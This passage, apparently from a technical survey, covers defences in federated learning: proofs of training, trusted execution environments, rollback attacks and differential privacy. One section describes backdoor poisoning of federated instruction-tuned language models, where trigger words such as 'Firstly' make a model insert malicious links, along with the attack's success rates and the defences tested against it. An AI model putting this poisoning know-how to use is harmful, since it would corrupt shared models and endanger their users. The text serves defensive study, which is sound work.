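The verifier can pick two random numbers, say 1 and 5, and multiply both sides by them. On the left, multiplying by the second matrix gives (2, 16), and multiplying that by the first gives (34, 70). The right side also gives (34, 70), so the claim passes. If the client had written 7 instead of 6, the right side would have given (39, 70). For large matrices, this check takes far less computation than the full multiplication. Zero-knowledge proofs apply similar random checks to committed numbers that the verifier never sees.

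Producing the proof is the computationally demanding part. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, explains that training is much harder to prove than running a finished model because it takes longer, often involves randomness and carries its state from one step to the next. Rizzini and colleagues estimate that proving one training step takes about 100 times the computing resources of proving one use of the model. Operations such as setting negative numbers to zero are also hard to prove, because the proofs use arithmetic in which numbers have no natural sign.

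In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) collected the overhead figures below from earlier papers, except for the last row, which comes from *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025).

| System | Model | Time to prove | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkPoT | Logistic regression, about 1,000 parameters | 600 seconds, plus 3,690 to commit | 30 seconds |
| Kaizen | VGG-11, 10.1 million parameters | 882 seconds per step | 0.13 seconds |
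| ZKAudit | MobileNet v2, 3.5 million parameters | 328 seconds per step | 0.006 seconds |
| Confidential-DPproof | Logistic regression with differential privacy, 41,000 parameters | 100 hours | 100 hours, with the verifier online throughout |
| Verifiable fine-tuning | Small adapters on a language model | 17 to 31 seconds per step | 0.008 seconds |

At Kaizen's speed, the largest hospital would need about six days to prove the 600 steps of a single round. Proving adapter training is much faster because the client trains far fewer parameters. At 17 seconds per step, 600 steps would take a little under three hours.

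Liang and colleagues avoid most of this computation by having the client prove how well its finished model performs, rather than how it was trained. The client first commits to the model. The auditor then chooses test data, and the client proves how well the committed model performs on them. The proof takes 41 to 59 seconds for language models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, however long they trained. These times are sums of separate measurements of the main operations, so a complete proof may take somewhat longer.

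A proof of performance is a weak defence in a federation. A free-rider could submit the global model it had just received, which would perform about as well as it did in the previous round. The auditor could ask for proof of improvement, which the system also supports, but late in training even an honest client may improve the model very little. A backdoored model could also pass.

For the ten hospitals, signed hardware records currently look more practical than proofs of every training step. But checking those records in a dispute years later would depend on the chip maker's certificates and online services, which change over time, as Rizzini and colleagues point out. A zero-knowledge proof doesn't depend on the chip maker, so a federation that trains only small adapters might decide it is worth three extra hours of computing per round.

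## What if the client runs the right code on bad data?

Attestation and signed training records show how a client computed its update, but not whether its data were any good. Write $T$ for the approved training program, $w_t$ for the global model and $D$ for the client's dataset. An honest run produces the update

$$u = T(w_t, D)$$

The problem follows in four steps:

1. Attestation identifies $T$. Signed records can also confirm that the client started from $w_t$, and that $u$ came from running $T$ on a dataset with a particular hash.
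2. Data poisoning changes $D$ and leaves $T$ and $w_t$ alone.
3. The hardware signs the record whatever $D$ contains, since a false dataset has a hash just as a true one does.
4. A valid record is therefore compatible with a poisoned update.

Better hardware would not solve this problem. The processor has only the X-ray file, so it cannot check whether the patient has pneumonia. Zhang and colleagues say that their monitoring system, Sentinel, mitigates both data poisoning and model poisoning, but it would miss any changes someone made to the files before the program loaded them.

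### Bad data at the ten hospitals

Suppose all ten hospitals run the approved program in TEEs and produce a signed record for every step. Bad data could still enter in several ways:

- **Mislabelled scans.** An employee at the largest hospital relabels 3,000 pneumonia X-rays as healthy before the hospital commits to its dataset. The program then carries out all 600 steps correctly.
- **A manipulated scanner.** An intruder alters a scanner's software so that it adds a faint mark to every image from a routine screening clinic, where nearly all the patients are healthy. The radiologists label every image correctly, but the model may learn that the mark means healthy lungs. Nobody at the hospital has done anything wrong.
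- **Copied public images.** A hospital that doesn't want to help its rivals trains on X-rays from a public collection. It does all the computing but adds nothing that the others couldn't have downloaded themselves.

The hospital with the public images is still a free-rider, even though it saves no computing power. Guo and colleagues mention a milder version, in which a client promises to train on a hospital's patient data but uses only some of it to cut costs.

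### How far can bad data move the model?

In the three-client example used to explain federated averaging, client A has a tenth of the examples, with a mean of 2. Suppose the approved program rejects any measurement outside 0 to 10. A can then do the most harm by replacing all its data with 10s, which moves the final model from 8 to 8.8. Without attestation, A could have sent any number. Robust aggregation would still struggle to detect the fake 10s, because client C's honest mean is also 10.

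The limits are less clear for neural networks. Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, took gradients that a model poisoner might send and searched for images that would produce similar ones. Attackers use the same technique, gradient matching, to reconstruct private data. A CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 numbers, far fewer than a typical network has parameters, so images can imitate only some malicious gradients. The attack was less effective overall than sending the gradients directly, but it could still reduce a network to random guessing with as little as 1% of the data poisoned.

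That was a worst case, in which the attacker knew the current model and added freshly made images at every training step. A hospital sees the global model only between rounds, and a program that reads a fixed dataset would not accept new images during its 600 steps. Bouaziz and colleagues note that earlier attacks on neural networks, which prepared the poison once, lowered accuracy only slightly. *XFED* (2026) also describes data poisoning as minimally effective at reducing accuracy.

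Forcing attackers to act only through their training data does not always restrict them much. *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) proves that data poisoning can reproduce every gradient attack in certain personalised systems, where each client gets its own model. The proof requires the system to guarantee accurate learning for any client with enough honest data, and it does not directly cover ten hospitals that share one classifier.

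Most of this disagreement concerns untargeted damage. A backdoor needs far less bad data.

### Poisoned data at honest clients

Organisations that fine-tune language models often collect examples from users, contractors or public websites. An outsider can plant poisoned examples in these sources, and honest clients may then train on them. *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (Zhao, Hu and Liu, 2026) studies this problem in federated instruction tuning, which trains a language model on pairs of requests and responses.

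In one experiment, ten clients trained adapters for two 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Llama 2, over 100 rounds. Every client followed the protocol, but the training data included poisoned examples that taught the model to add a malicious link to its answer whenever a question contained a trigger. The trigger was either an ordinary word, "Firstly", or a rare string such as "cf".

With the poison spread across all the clients, poisoning 10% of the training data made the backdoor work on 93% to nearly 100% of questions with a trigger. Poisoning 2% was enough for a success rate above 70%, and accuracy on ordinary questions barely fell.

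The explanation lies in how the updates add up. Zhao and colleagues model the update from an affected client $k$ as

$$\Delta_k \approx (1-\lambda)\,\Delta_k^{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\Delta_k^{\text{backdoor}} + \text{noise}$$

where $\lambda$ is the contribution of the poisoned examples. The backdoor parts all point in much the same direction. If one client in ten is affected, averaging reduces its backdoor part to a tenth. If all ten are affected, averaging doesn't reduce it at all. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026), a review of data problems in federated learning, cites the argument that aggregation dilutes poisoned data, but this works only when few clients have any. In the experiments, poisoning 10% of the examples at one client in ten gave a success rate below 1%. At four clients in ten, it exceeded 60%.

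The results are more mixed than the abstract's claim that existing defences are fundamentally ineffective here. Krum and FreqFed, a filter that checks updates for unusual frequency patterns, kept the attack's success rate close to zero while fewer than half the clients had poisoned data. They failed once most clients were affected, because poisoned updates were then the norm and there was no malicious client to exclude.

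### Cleaning the data before training

If the clients are honest, they can help by cleaning their own data. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ProtegoFed*, designed a way for them to do this together without sharing any examples:

1. Before training starts, each client computes the gradient that each of its examples would produce in a small part of the last layer. It converts these gradients into frequencies, because models tend to learn backdoors through lower-frequency patterns than ordinary tasks.
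2. The client groups similar examples and sends the server the average of its largest group.
3. The server groups these averages, takes the largest group and sends its average back to all the clients.
4. Each client adds this shared average to its own examples, groups them again and keeps only the group that contains it.

The shared average helps a client whose data are mostly poisoned, because on its own the client would treat the poisoned data as normal.

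The main tests used 25 clients, each with 10% poisoned data. The table shows how often the backdoor worked on four question-answering datasets when the trigger was a rare string. GraCeFul is an earlier cleaning method that each client ran separately.

| Dataset | No defence | Krum | FreqFed | GraCeFul | ProtegoFed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 98% | 97% | 98% | 80% | 0% |
| FreebaseQA | 78% | 74% | 94% | 0% | 0% |
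| CoQA | 99% | 99% | 99% | 1% | 0% |
| NQ | 99% | 99% | 99% | 1% | 0% |

ProtegoFed also reached 0% with three other kinds of trigger. GraCeFul did well on three of these datasets, so sharing information matters more in some cases than others. The extra work took about 13 seconds, roughly 1% of the training time.

Cleaning can also remove good data. On the smallest model tested, ProtegoFed found 95% of the poisoned examples, but the published scores imply that nearly half of what it removed was clean. When there was no poison, filtering lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. These tests used questions and answers, so they don't show whether a similar filter for X-rays would discard scans from the lung centre's unusual patients.

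The method also assumes that clean data form the largest group overall. It still worked when poisoned data dominated at 60% of the clients, but those clients were split between two attackers with different triggers, so the clean 40% remained the largest group. It fails if most of the data at every client are poisoned.

A malicious client could skip the cleaning. Attestation can prevent this if the cleaning program is one of the approved steps. In VerifiableFL, the system of signed training records, the cleaning step produces a record containing the hash of the cleaned dataset. An auditor checks that the training step used a dataset with the same hash, without seeing the data. Guo and colleagues tested this with a program that removes abusive text. The cleaning took 257 seconds per client and added 2% to the overhead of training GPT-2.

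The record proves only that the filter ran. A filter for abusive text would pass a politely worded false diagnosis, and an attacker who has the approved filter can test poisoned examples against it until some get through.

### Fixing the data in advance

A data commitment exposes any later change to the dataset. It matters most against adaptive poisoning, in which the attacker studies each new global model and adjusts the data accordingly. The attack by Bouaziz and colleagues depends on such adjustments. In a storage test of VerifiableFL, checking the data against the commitment reduced read speed by 62%.

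The commitment doesn't protect against data that were already bad when the client committed to them. It also doesn't show that a hospital included all its patients, unless someone independently knows what the full dataset should contain. If a federation runs for months, hospitals will want to add new patients, so it needs rules for new commitments, each of which is another chance to add poisoned data.

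### Limiting how much each client can add

An attested program can cap the size of each client's dataset. In Shejwalkar and colleagues' tests, a cap of 100 times the average was enough against untargeted data poisoning. That cap suits phones but is too loose for the ten hospitals, which average 10,000 images each. It would allow each hospital a million images, far more than any of them has. A cap low enough to restrain the largest hospital would also discard some of its honest data.

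Another option is to give every client the same weight, so that nobody gains by claiming more data. This would reduce the largest hospital's weight from 0.30 to 0.10 but raise the smallest one's from 0.02 to 0.10. An attacker who had broken into the smallest hospital would then have five times as much influence.

### Signing images at the scanner

A scanner could hold a private key in secure hardware and sign each image as it takes it. DICOM, the standard format for medical images, already supports digital signatures. The approved training program would check each signature against a list of the members' scanners before using the image. This would exclude public images from other scanners and images edited after the scan. The program could also reject repeated signatures, so a hospital couldn't inflate its dataset with copies.

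Several gaps would remain:

- The scanner doesn't know the diagnosis, so its signature can't cover the label. A radiologist could sign the label separately, which would show who made the diagnosis but not that it was right.
- Correct labels are not enough either. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* describes clean-label poisoning, in which a certification process guarantees the labels and the attacker makes imperceptible changes to the inputs. The scanner's signature would reveal changes made after the scan, but not those made by the scanner's own software.
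- Someone could put a false object in front of a genuine scanner. Zhang and colleagues likewise say that Sentinel does not directly defend against physical attacks such as those on sensors.
- Images already in the archive have no signatures. A hospital would have to leave them out or accept them on trust.

### Testing updates on other clients' data

A server without patients of its own can't easily test whether an update is harmful, but the other hospitals can. The difficulty is privacy, because an update can reveal the data behind it. Rieger, Krauß and colleagues (2022), in *CrowdGuard*, address this by running the tests inside TEEs:

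1. Each client trains a local model and sends it, encrypted, to a TEE on the server.
2. The server sends all the local models to TEEs at the clients. Both sides check attestation first, so no client can read another's model.
3. Each client's TEE runs every model on that client's own data and records the output of every layer in the network.
4. It measures how far each model's outputs differ from the global model's, using the client's own model for comparison. If statistical tests find a significant difference between the models, it sets the smaller group aside and tests the rest again.
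5. Each client votes on every model. The server groups similar sets of votes, discards the smaller group, and follows the most common set of votes in the other.

Looking at every layer helps because a backdoored model gives normal answers to ordinary images. The backdoor still changes some of the intermediate values.

In the standard test, 9 of 20 clients were malicious and adapted their models to avoid detection. CrowdGuard found every poisoned model and rejected no honest ones. It did equally well with 49 malicious clients out of 100, and when each client had images of only one class. It failed only in the first round of training from a random starting model, when it accepted every client's model, but the backdoor was not successfully implanted in that round. Testing 20 models took 29.5 seconds in an SGX enclave and 18.1 seconds on the same processor without one.

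These results are unusually clean and come from MNIST and CIFAR-10, so they need repeating on medical images. The design is also vulnerable to the problem it is meant to solve, because a malicious client can give its own TEE false test data, and the approved testing program will then produce a false vote. Rieger and colleagues acknowledge that client-side TEEs protect "the models' confidentiality but not the votes' integrity". The design therefore needs most clients to be honest. In the language-model experiments, most clients were honest but had poisoned data, and CrowdGuard would probably treat their models as normal.

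*PoCQ* (2026) addresses federations without a central server. Each validator publishes evidence for its decision, which other members can recompute or challenge. The checks use a few measurements of the update itself, so members don't need a common test dataset. *PoCQ* reports 49% better detection precision than the best existing frameworks on non-IID data.

### Why attestation and robust aggregation work better together

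With attestation, a malicious client can send only updates that the approved program could produce from some dataset. Robust aggregation then limits how much those updates can change the model, provided that most clients have good data.

The combination still has gaps. Bouaziz and colleagues' attack with poisoned images succeeded even against a robust aggregation rule, although it needed access that a data commitment would remove.

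Zhao and colleagues' tests of ProtegoFed show that a second defense can add a lot of protection. In the tests, 40% of the clients were malicious: they skipped the cleaning, trained on poisoned data and sent the server misleading averages. With FreqFed alone, the backdoor worked about 98% of the time, because the honest clients' data were also contaminated. It worked 40% of the time with ProtegoFed alone and never with both. Attestation could have made the malicious clients run the cleaning program, but the researchers did not test that.

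Some bad data would pass every automated check, so someone would have to examine the images. If the largest hospital has committed to its dataset, an auditor can pick images from it at random and ask an outside radiologist to read them. If 10% of the labels are false, a sample of 30 images has a 96% chance of including at least one false label, but if only 2% are false, it takes about 150 images to get a similar chance. Radiologists disagree about borderline cases, so one doubtful label would prove little, but several clear pneumonias labelled healthy would justify a closer look.

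## Can a trusted execution environment at the server keep client data private?

The technology company that runs the hospitals' server could put the program that combines the updates inside a TEE. A round would then work as follows:

1. Each hospital checks the TEE's attestation report, which contains the measurement of the combining program and a public key.
2. If the measurement matches the program that the hospitals reviewed, the hospital encrypts its model update so that only the software in the TEE can read it.
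3. The company's ordinary software receives the encrypted updates and passes them to the TEE.
4. The TEE decrypts the updates, combines them and releases only the result.

The company can still see who sent an update and when, but not what it contains. If the company changed the program to leak individual updates, the measurement would change and the hospitals would stop sending updates. The TEE could also sign each global model, so the company couldn't swap in one designed to draw out private data. The hospitals would still have to check the starting model themselves.

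### Inspecting updates that the operator can't see

Secure aggregation conflicts with robust aggregation because it hides the individual updates that robust aggregation has to compare. In the earlier example, four honest clients sent 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.5, and an attacker sent −20. With secure aggregation, the server receives only the total, −15.6, and can do little except divide it by five. A TEE has all five numbers, so it can apply the trimmed mean and release 0.97.

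*SEAR*, by Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2022), was an early system of this kind, built on Intel SGX. It has two ways of storing updates to cope with SGX's small memory, and uses sampling to look for malicious ones. SEAR combined updates four to six times as fast as an earlier cryptographic method that had no protection against malicious clients. A more recent design, *Robust Blockchain-Based Federated Learning*, runs Krum, trimmed mean and the median in the TEEs of a blockchain network, so it doesn't rely on one machine as SEAR does, a weakness that *Voltran* (2024) points out.

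The choice of aggregation rule affects privacy as well as robustness. Krum selects a single client's update, so a TEE that runs Krum would publish one hospital's complete update in every round, and anyone who received it could try gradient inversion. Trimmed mean averages values from several clients and reveals less.

Cryptographers are also trying to resolve the conflict without special hardware. *ByzSFL* (2025) explains that the usual robust rules are too complex to run efficiently on encrypted numbers. *SRFed* (2026) combines a robust rule designed for non-IID data with functional encryption, which lets a server compute one agreed function of encrypted data and learn only the result.

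### Meta's Papaya

Papaya is a federated-learning system for phones that Huba, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) built at Meta. It gives the TEE a much smaller job.

They wanted each phone to train and upload whenever it was ready. In their measurements, a round that waited for 1,000 phones took 21 times as long as the average phone needed to train. But the usual form of secure aggregation requires the phones in a round to form a group and agree on masks with each other. In Papaya, each phone agrees on a mask with the TEE instead:

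1. The phone checks the TEE's attestation and shares a secret random seed with it, usually 16 bytes long.
2. The phone expands the seed into a mask as long as the model, adds the mask to its update and sends the masked update to the ordinary server.
3. The ordinary server adds up the masked updates as they arrive.
4. Once there are enough, the TEE regenerates the masks from the seeds and gives the server their sum.
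5. The server subtracts this sum and updates the model.

Suppose three phones have updates of −0.1, 0.3 and 1.8, and their masks are 50, 20 and 7. The server receives 49.9, 20.3 and 8.8, which add up to 79. The TEE supplies the sum of the masks, 77, and the server subtracts it to get the correct total of 2.

Huba and colleagues estimated that moving updates from 1,000 phones into a TEE would take about 6.5 seconds for a 20-megabyte model, since the updates would total 20 gigabytes. The seeds total only 16 kilobytes. In tests on a population of nearly 100 million Android phones, training without fixed rounds was up to five times as fast as training with them.

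However, this design loses SEAR's advantage, because neither the TEE nor the server can run Krum or check an update's norm. The TEE never receives the updates, and the server receives only masked ones. Huba and colleagues also assumed an honest-but-curious server and left differential privacy for future work.

### Google's system: uploading the data itself

The Gboard system that Daly and colleagues described in September 2026 moves training as well as aggregation into TEEs on Google's servers. Phones no longer compute gradients but upload encrypted training data, and a key service controls which programs can decrypt it. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) had already described the same key service, which Google was then using for statistics.

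1. Google writes an access policy, which contains the training program itself and the hashes of the software that will run it. It publishes the policy in a public log, along with a record of the key service's software.
2. A phone fetches an encryption key from the key service, which runs in a group of TEEs. The phone checks that both the key service's software and the access policy are in the log.
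3. The phone encrypts its training data, ties them to the policy and uploads them to ordinary storage.
4. When enough data have arrived, Google starts the training program in a TEE. The key service checks that TEE's attestation and releases the decryption keys only if its software matches the policy.
5. The main TEE divides the work among other TEEs, after checking their attestation too.
6. The program trains the model with differential privacy and releases versions of it to Google.

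The public log prevents Google from quietly giving one phone a looser policy than everyone else's. The software is open source, so anyone can compile it and compare the hash with the one in the log. Somebody still has to read the code and confirm that it adds enough noise, but that person no longer has to be the phone's owner. While the program is running, Google can also load private settings or secret code that processes each user's data separately. Auditors can't read the secret code, so they have to confirm that the noise is sufficient whatever that code does.

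The decryption keys expire. If they last 30 days and Google spends six days collecting data, it has 24 days left for training. A TEE has no reliable clock, so the key service records the latest time it has received from the host. According to Cheu and colleagues, Google would gain little by lying about the time. Phones would refuse to upload if it set the clock far back, because new keys would look expired, and setting the clock far forward would make the service erase the keys to data already collected. They still describe the expiry as best-effort and say that outsiders can't verify it.

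Because a TEE adds the noise, phone owners don't have to trust Google to add it, and their phones don't have to add their own. If noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ is enough to hide any single phone's contribution, and each of $n$ phones independently adds that much, the total noise has standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{n}$. With the 6,500 phones that Google uses per round, that is about 81 times as much noise as a TEE would need to add.

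### What Google gained

Daly and colleagues compared the new system with the old one on Japanese and English language models for Gboard.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Devices contributing to the Japanese model | 8.5 million, during 38 days of training | 17.8 million, collected in about six days before training |
| Most rounds that any device joined (English, 5,000 rounds) | 8 | 3 |
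| Fewest rounds between a device's contributions (same model) | 561 | 1,822 |
| Privacy budget in a live test (English) | 0.641 | 0.215 |
| Training time for the live test | 2 months | 3 weeks |

Under the old system, only 24% of the 35.5 million phones that were available at some point during training finished a task. Of the rest, 20.5 million never received one, and 6.5 million received one but never finished it, for instance because their owners unplugged them. Interruptions became rare under the new system because preparing an upload takes a phone much less work than training. The six days cover only data collection, so comparing them directly with the 38 days exaggerates the gain in speed.

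Collecting the data before training also reduces the noise needed for a given privacy guarantee. Training an English model for 5,000 rounds with 6,500 phones per round takes 32.5 million contributions. With 11.8 million uploads, the program can limit each phone to three contributions and space them far apart. In the old system, phones took part when they happened to be available, some of them eight times, and the same guarantee required almost twice as much noise.

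The privacy budget in the table uses a measure called zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP), in which a smaller number, $\rho$, means stronger privacy. A standard formula converts it to the $\varepsilon$ used earlier:

$$\varepsilon = \rho + 2\sqrt{\rho \ln(1/\delta)}$$

With $\delta$ at $10^{-10}$, the budget of 0.641 gives an $\varepsilon$ of about 8.3, and 0.215 gives about 4.7. Cutting the budget to about a third doesn't quite halve $\varepsilon$, but it lowers the worst-case factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ from about 4,100 to 106.

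The stronger privacy did not make the keyboard noticeably worse. When Google tested the models on groups of 3.5 million devices each, typing speed and the share of suggested words that users changed stayed about the same.

So far, Google has trained models with up to 10 million parameters this way, slightly fewer than the ResNet-18 image classifier in Casella's speed tests has. Daly and colleagues expect that much larger models may need GPUs in the TEEs and faster communication between the TEEs.

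### Is this still federated learning?

By the original definition, it isn't, because the data leave people's phones.

Google researchers proposed a broader definition of federated learning in 2024. It requires clients to keep full control over their data, over which programs can use it, and over how those programs anonymise the results, but it doesn't specify where the computing takes place. By that definition, the new system is arguably more federated than the old one, in which phone owners couldn't check what Google's servers did with their updates.

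The new definition has some justification, since keeping data on the phone was only a means to privacy, and the updates that left the phone could reveal private data anyway. But someone who extracts the keys from the new system's TEEs can read everything that people uploaded, until the keys expire, whereas someone who broke into the old server would get model updates, which secure aggregation might have masked.

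The new design also makes model poisoning by clients impossible as long as the TEEs remain secure, because phones no longer send updates that an attacker could fabricate. An attacker can still upload false text, and Cheu and colleagues acknowledge that the key service doesn't stop anyone from injecting data from fake clients.

The ten hospitals may have chosen federated learning because their records have to stay on site. Sweden's privacy authority considered even the sharing of model parameters a disclosure of patient data, so moving an encrypted copy of the records to a company's cloud would probably be harder to get approved. The hospitals could instead keep training locally and use a TEE only to combine their updates.

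### Choosing who takes part

A TEE protects the program inside it, but the host still controls the network and the disk. In *DIST-FL*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined what a malicious operator could do with that control without breaking the hardware.

The operator can drop messages. If the program starts combining updates after a fixed time, the operator could block every update except one, and the combined result would be that client's own update. The program can require a minimum number of clients, but the operator might then add fake clients to reach it.

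Dropping messages can also bias the model. The company that runs the hospitals' server could discard the lung centre's updates and blame the network. It wouldn't need to know in advance which hospital had which patients, because it could leave out different hospitals and compare the resulting models.

Wu and colleagues tested this with photographs from CIFAR-10. When the operator of a single TEE excluded clients that had pictures of trucks, the model recognised only 12.5% of trucks, compared with 84.0% under their own defence. When the operator let through only 20 updates per round instead of 50, overall accuracy was 72%, compared with 86.6%. It is unclear how long these tests ran, because the paper gives 86.6% as the normal accuracy after 1,000 rounds but also says that the security tests lasted 30 rounds.

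VerifiableFL's signed records would reveal the missing update, but not whether the company or the network was to blame.

### Restoring an old state

A TEE loses the contents of its memory when the machine restarts, so the program has to save its state on the operator's disk to survive a crash. Encryption stops the operator from reading or editing the saved state, but not from restoring an older copy. This rollback attack lets the operator repeat a round with different inputs.

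If $k$ clients have equal weight, $G_1$ is the average of all their updates, and $G_2$ is the average without client $j$, then client $j$'s update is

$$u_j = k\,G_1 - (k-1)\,G_2$$

The updates from the four honest clients in the earlier example average 1.1. If the operator restores the old state and repeats the round without the last client, the average is 0.967. Four times 1.1 minus three times 0.967 is 1.5, which is the update that client sent. The operator can recover every update by repeating the round once per client.

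With Krum, each run releases one client's update, so the operator only has to find out whose it is by leaving out one client at a time. For 50 clients, about 1,225 runs would be enough, because the attempts for successive clients add up. Wu and colleagues put the maximum at $(k-1)!$ runs for $k$ clients, which multiplies the attempts and would make the attack infeasible for 50 clients.

Noise for differential privacy doesn't necessarily prevent this. If the program draws new noise each time, the operator can repeat a round 100 times and average the results, which reduces the noise to a tenth. If the noise is fixed in advance, the operator can cancel it completely, as Takagi and Hasegawa (2025) describe in *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting*. Suppose the noise for a round is 3.7 and a real client's update is 1.5. The operator runs the round with that client and fake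 clients that send zero, and gets 5.2. It then restores the old state, runs the round with only the fake clients and gets 3.7. Subtracting 3.7 from 5.2 gives the real client's update.

Not saving the state doesn't solve the problem either. The program would have to start again after every crash, and the clients couldn't tell a real crash from a false one. The operator could announce a crash, restart training with the honest clients and secretly continue the old run with fake ones. In the kind of training that Gboard uses, the noise in each round depends on the noise in earlier rounds, so the extra rounds would reveal information about the earlier noise and therefore about the real data it was hiding.

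Google's key service keeps its own record of each program's progress. The training program can release a result only if the service updates this record at the same time. In an example from Daly and colleagues, a program saves its state after every round and releases a model every 10 rounds. If it crashes during round 206, it can restart from the state saved after any of rounds 200 to 205, but no earlier, because it has already released the model from round 200. The service holds the record and the decryption keys in the memory of several TEEs, so if Google restarted them all to clear the record, it would also destroy the keys.

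Wu and colleagues judged that Papaya was open to both attacks, and that Google's 2024 design prevented repeated rounds but not biased selection. The 2026 system probably doesn't prevent biased selection either, because Google still stores the encrypted uploads and can see which ones each round uses, so it could presumably withhold some. Differential privacy doesn't make the selection fair, but it would still protect a phone whose data the program mixed only with fakes, because the noise is large enough on its own to hide any one phone's data.

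### Several servers that check each other

DIST-FL, the defence that Wu and colleagues propose, replaces the single server with $2f+1$ servers, each with its own TEE, and tolerates up to $f$ dishonest operators. With five servers, two can be dishonest. In each round, one server acts as leader:

1. The leader's TEE generates a random number, and the servers record it in a shared ledger that nobody can rewind. Every server uses this number to compute the same list of clients for the round.
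2. The clients train and send their encrypted updates to the servers.
3. The leader announces which updates it has. Any server with an update that the leader lacks sends it over.
4. The leader waits for confirmations from $f+1$ servers, which is three in this case. At most two are dishonest, so at least one honest server has had the chance to supply whatever the leader left out.
5. The leader's TEE combines the updates, and the servers record the encrypted result in the ledger before anyone can use it. The leader can't later replace it with a different result for the same round.

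Recording only the combined result keeps the ledger small. In tests, DIST-FL reached 84% accuracy in about 2,350 seconds, while a version that recorded every client's update was at 33% after 2,480 seconds. A purely cryptographic alternative, which needs no trust in TEEs, was at 39% after 2,097 seconds. A single TEE reached 84% in about 1,210 seconds, so DIST-FL's extra protection nearly doubled the training time, although according to the abstract it matches the performance of a single TEE.

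DIST-FL also needs a majority of honest operators. Running five servers in the same company's cloud would add little protection, because that company could control them all. The ten hospitals are better placed than most, since nine of them could each run a server, and the system would then tolerate four dishonest ones. A company with a billion phone users would have to find independent organisations willing to run its servers.

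### Clients as auditors

Takagi and Hasegawa, who work for the Japanese internet company LY Corporation, use a single server and have the clients check it. Their design prevents the operator from continuing training from two different versions of the state:

1. At the end of each round, the TEE produces a signed record that includes a hash of the previous record and names a random group of clients as the next auditors.
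2. To start the next round, the operator loads the chain of records into a new TEE, which reports what it has loaded.
3. The auditors check the TEE's attestation and the latest record. An honest auditor signs only if it has never signed for that record before.
4. The TEE combines the clients' updates only after it has received a set number of signatures, which must be more than half the group.

Suppose 12 of 100 auditors are dishonest, and the TEE requires 60 signatures each time it continues from a record. To continue from the same record twice, the operator needs 120 signatures. The 88 honest auditors sign only once each and the 12 dishonest ones can sign twice, so the operator can get at most 112 and the attempt fails.

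The operator could succeed if the random draw selected enough dishonest clients. In the paper's example, where 10% of clients are dishonest and 10% drop out, 129 auditors are needed for a target failure probability of around one in 100 million. Each auditor does a small, fixed amount of work, however many clients there are.

The calculation depends on the share of dishonest clients, so this defence also needs the identity checks described earlier to keep the operator from registering thousands of fake clients. The operator still chooses which clients contribute to a round, within limits on how often each can take part. Client auditing works well against rollback attacks, but not against biased selection.

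### Hiding the model from the clients

A TEE at the server does not stop a client from learning about other clients' data by comparing successive global models. Running each client's training inside its own TEE can prevent this by hiding the model from the device's owner.

*PPFL* (Mo, Haddadi and colleagues, 2021) does this with Arm TrustZone on the clients and SGX on the server, training one layer at a time to save memory. The clients train the first layer inside their TEEs until it stops improving. That layer is then fixed and made public, and the clients start on the next. An attacker sees only the finished version of each layer, not the series of changes that led to it.

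In the tests, attempts to reconstruct images produced only noise, and attempts to infer whether a record was in the training data did no better than guessing. The clients used about 15% more processor time and 21% more energy. The threefold slowdown mentioned earlier applies to training every layer. Training only the first few layers gave comparable accuracy.

Ait Messaoud, Nitu and colleagues (2022) describe GradSec in *Shielding Federated Learning Systems against Inference Attacks with ARM TrustZone*. It protects only the layers that an attacker needs most. They tested it with LeNet-5, a small five-layer image classifier, and measured the overhead on a Raspberry Pi. For the last two attacks, the table gives the AUC, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

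| Attack | Layers in the TEE | Result without protection | Result with GradSec | Extra training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing an image | Second | Recognisable image | Blurred image | 20% |
| Membership inference | Fifth | 0.95 | 0.85 | 212% |
| Inferring a property, such as gender | Two at a time, changing between rounds | 0.99 | 0.78 | 58% |

Protecting the fifth layer was slow because it has far more parameters than the others, and reserving secure memory for those parameters took 4.7 of the 6.9 seconds. Ait Messaoud and colleagues made the attacks less accurate, but scores of 0.85 and 0.78 are still much better than guessing. They also simulated the protection in the attack tests by deleting the protected layers' gradients from the attacker's data. PPFL's results are stronger because it hides every layer during training.

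Neither system stops a client from harming the model. *Poisoning Prevention in Federated Learning and Differential Privacy* (2024) points out that both systems use TEEs for privacy and don't address poisoning.

### What the finished model gives away

Members of a federation usually want to use the finished model, so it eventually has to leave the TEE or at least accept outside queries. A TEE protects client data during the computation, but it can't prevent the model or its outputs from revealing too much about that data.

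Suppose a TEE releases the average of a measurement for 99 patients, which is 8.0. A new patient joins, and the TEE releases the average for all 100, which is 8.1. The totals are 792 and 810, so anyone who sees both averages can calculate that the new patient's measurement is 18, even if the hardware works correctly and every attestation is valid.

If the program had added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to each average, the same subtraction would typically be off by about 70 and reveal almost nothing about the patient. The averages would still be accurate enough for many purposes.

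Neural networks reveal their training data less directly, but membership inference exploits the same weakness. Mo and colleagues warn that PPFL's layers become vulnerable to membership inference once they are public, and suggest keeping the last layer inside the clients' TEEs even after training. That would protect the layer that reveals the most about membership, but everyone who used the model would need a suitable TEE, and the model's outputs could still reveal some information about the training data.

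Differential privacy limits the leak whatever the attacker does with the model, and attestation lets the clients confirm that the program really adds the noise. But the limit covers everything released from the same people's data, so each new model uses up more of the privacy budget. With zCDP the budgets add up, so four models at 0.215 each would total 0.86, which raises $\varepsilon$ from about 4.7 for one model to 9.8 for all four. If the ten hospitals retrained their classifier every year on the same patients, they would have to plan for this from the start.

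## What happens when the trusted hardware is broken?

Every defence that uses a TEE assumes that the hardware works as its maker describes. In 2025 and 2026, researchers showed several times that this assumption can fail on current Intel and AMD servers. In one case, the attacker adds a circuit board made from $159 of parts.

### Leaks, altered execution and stolen keys

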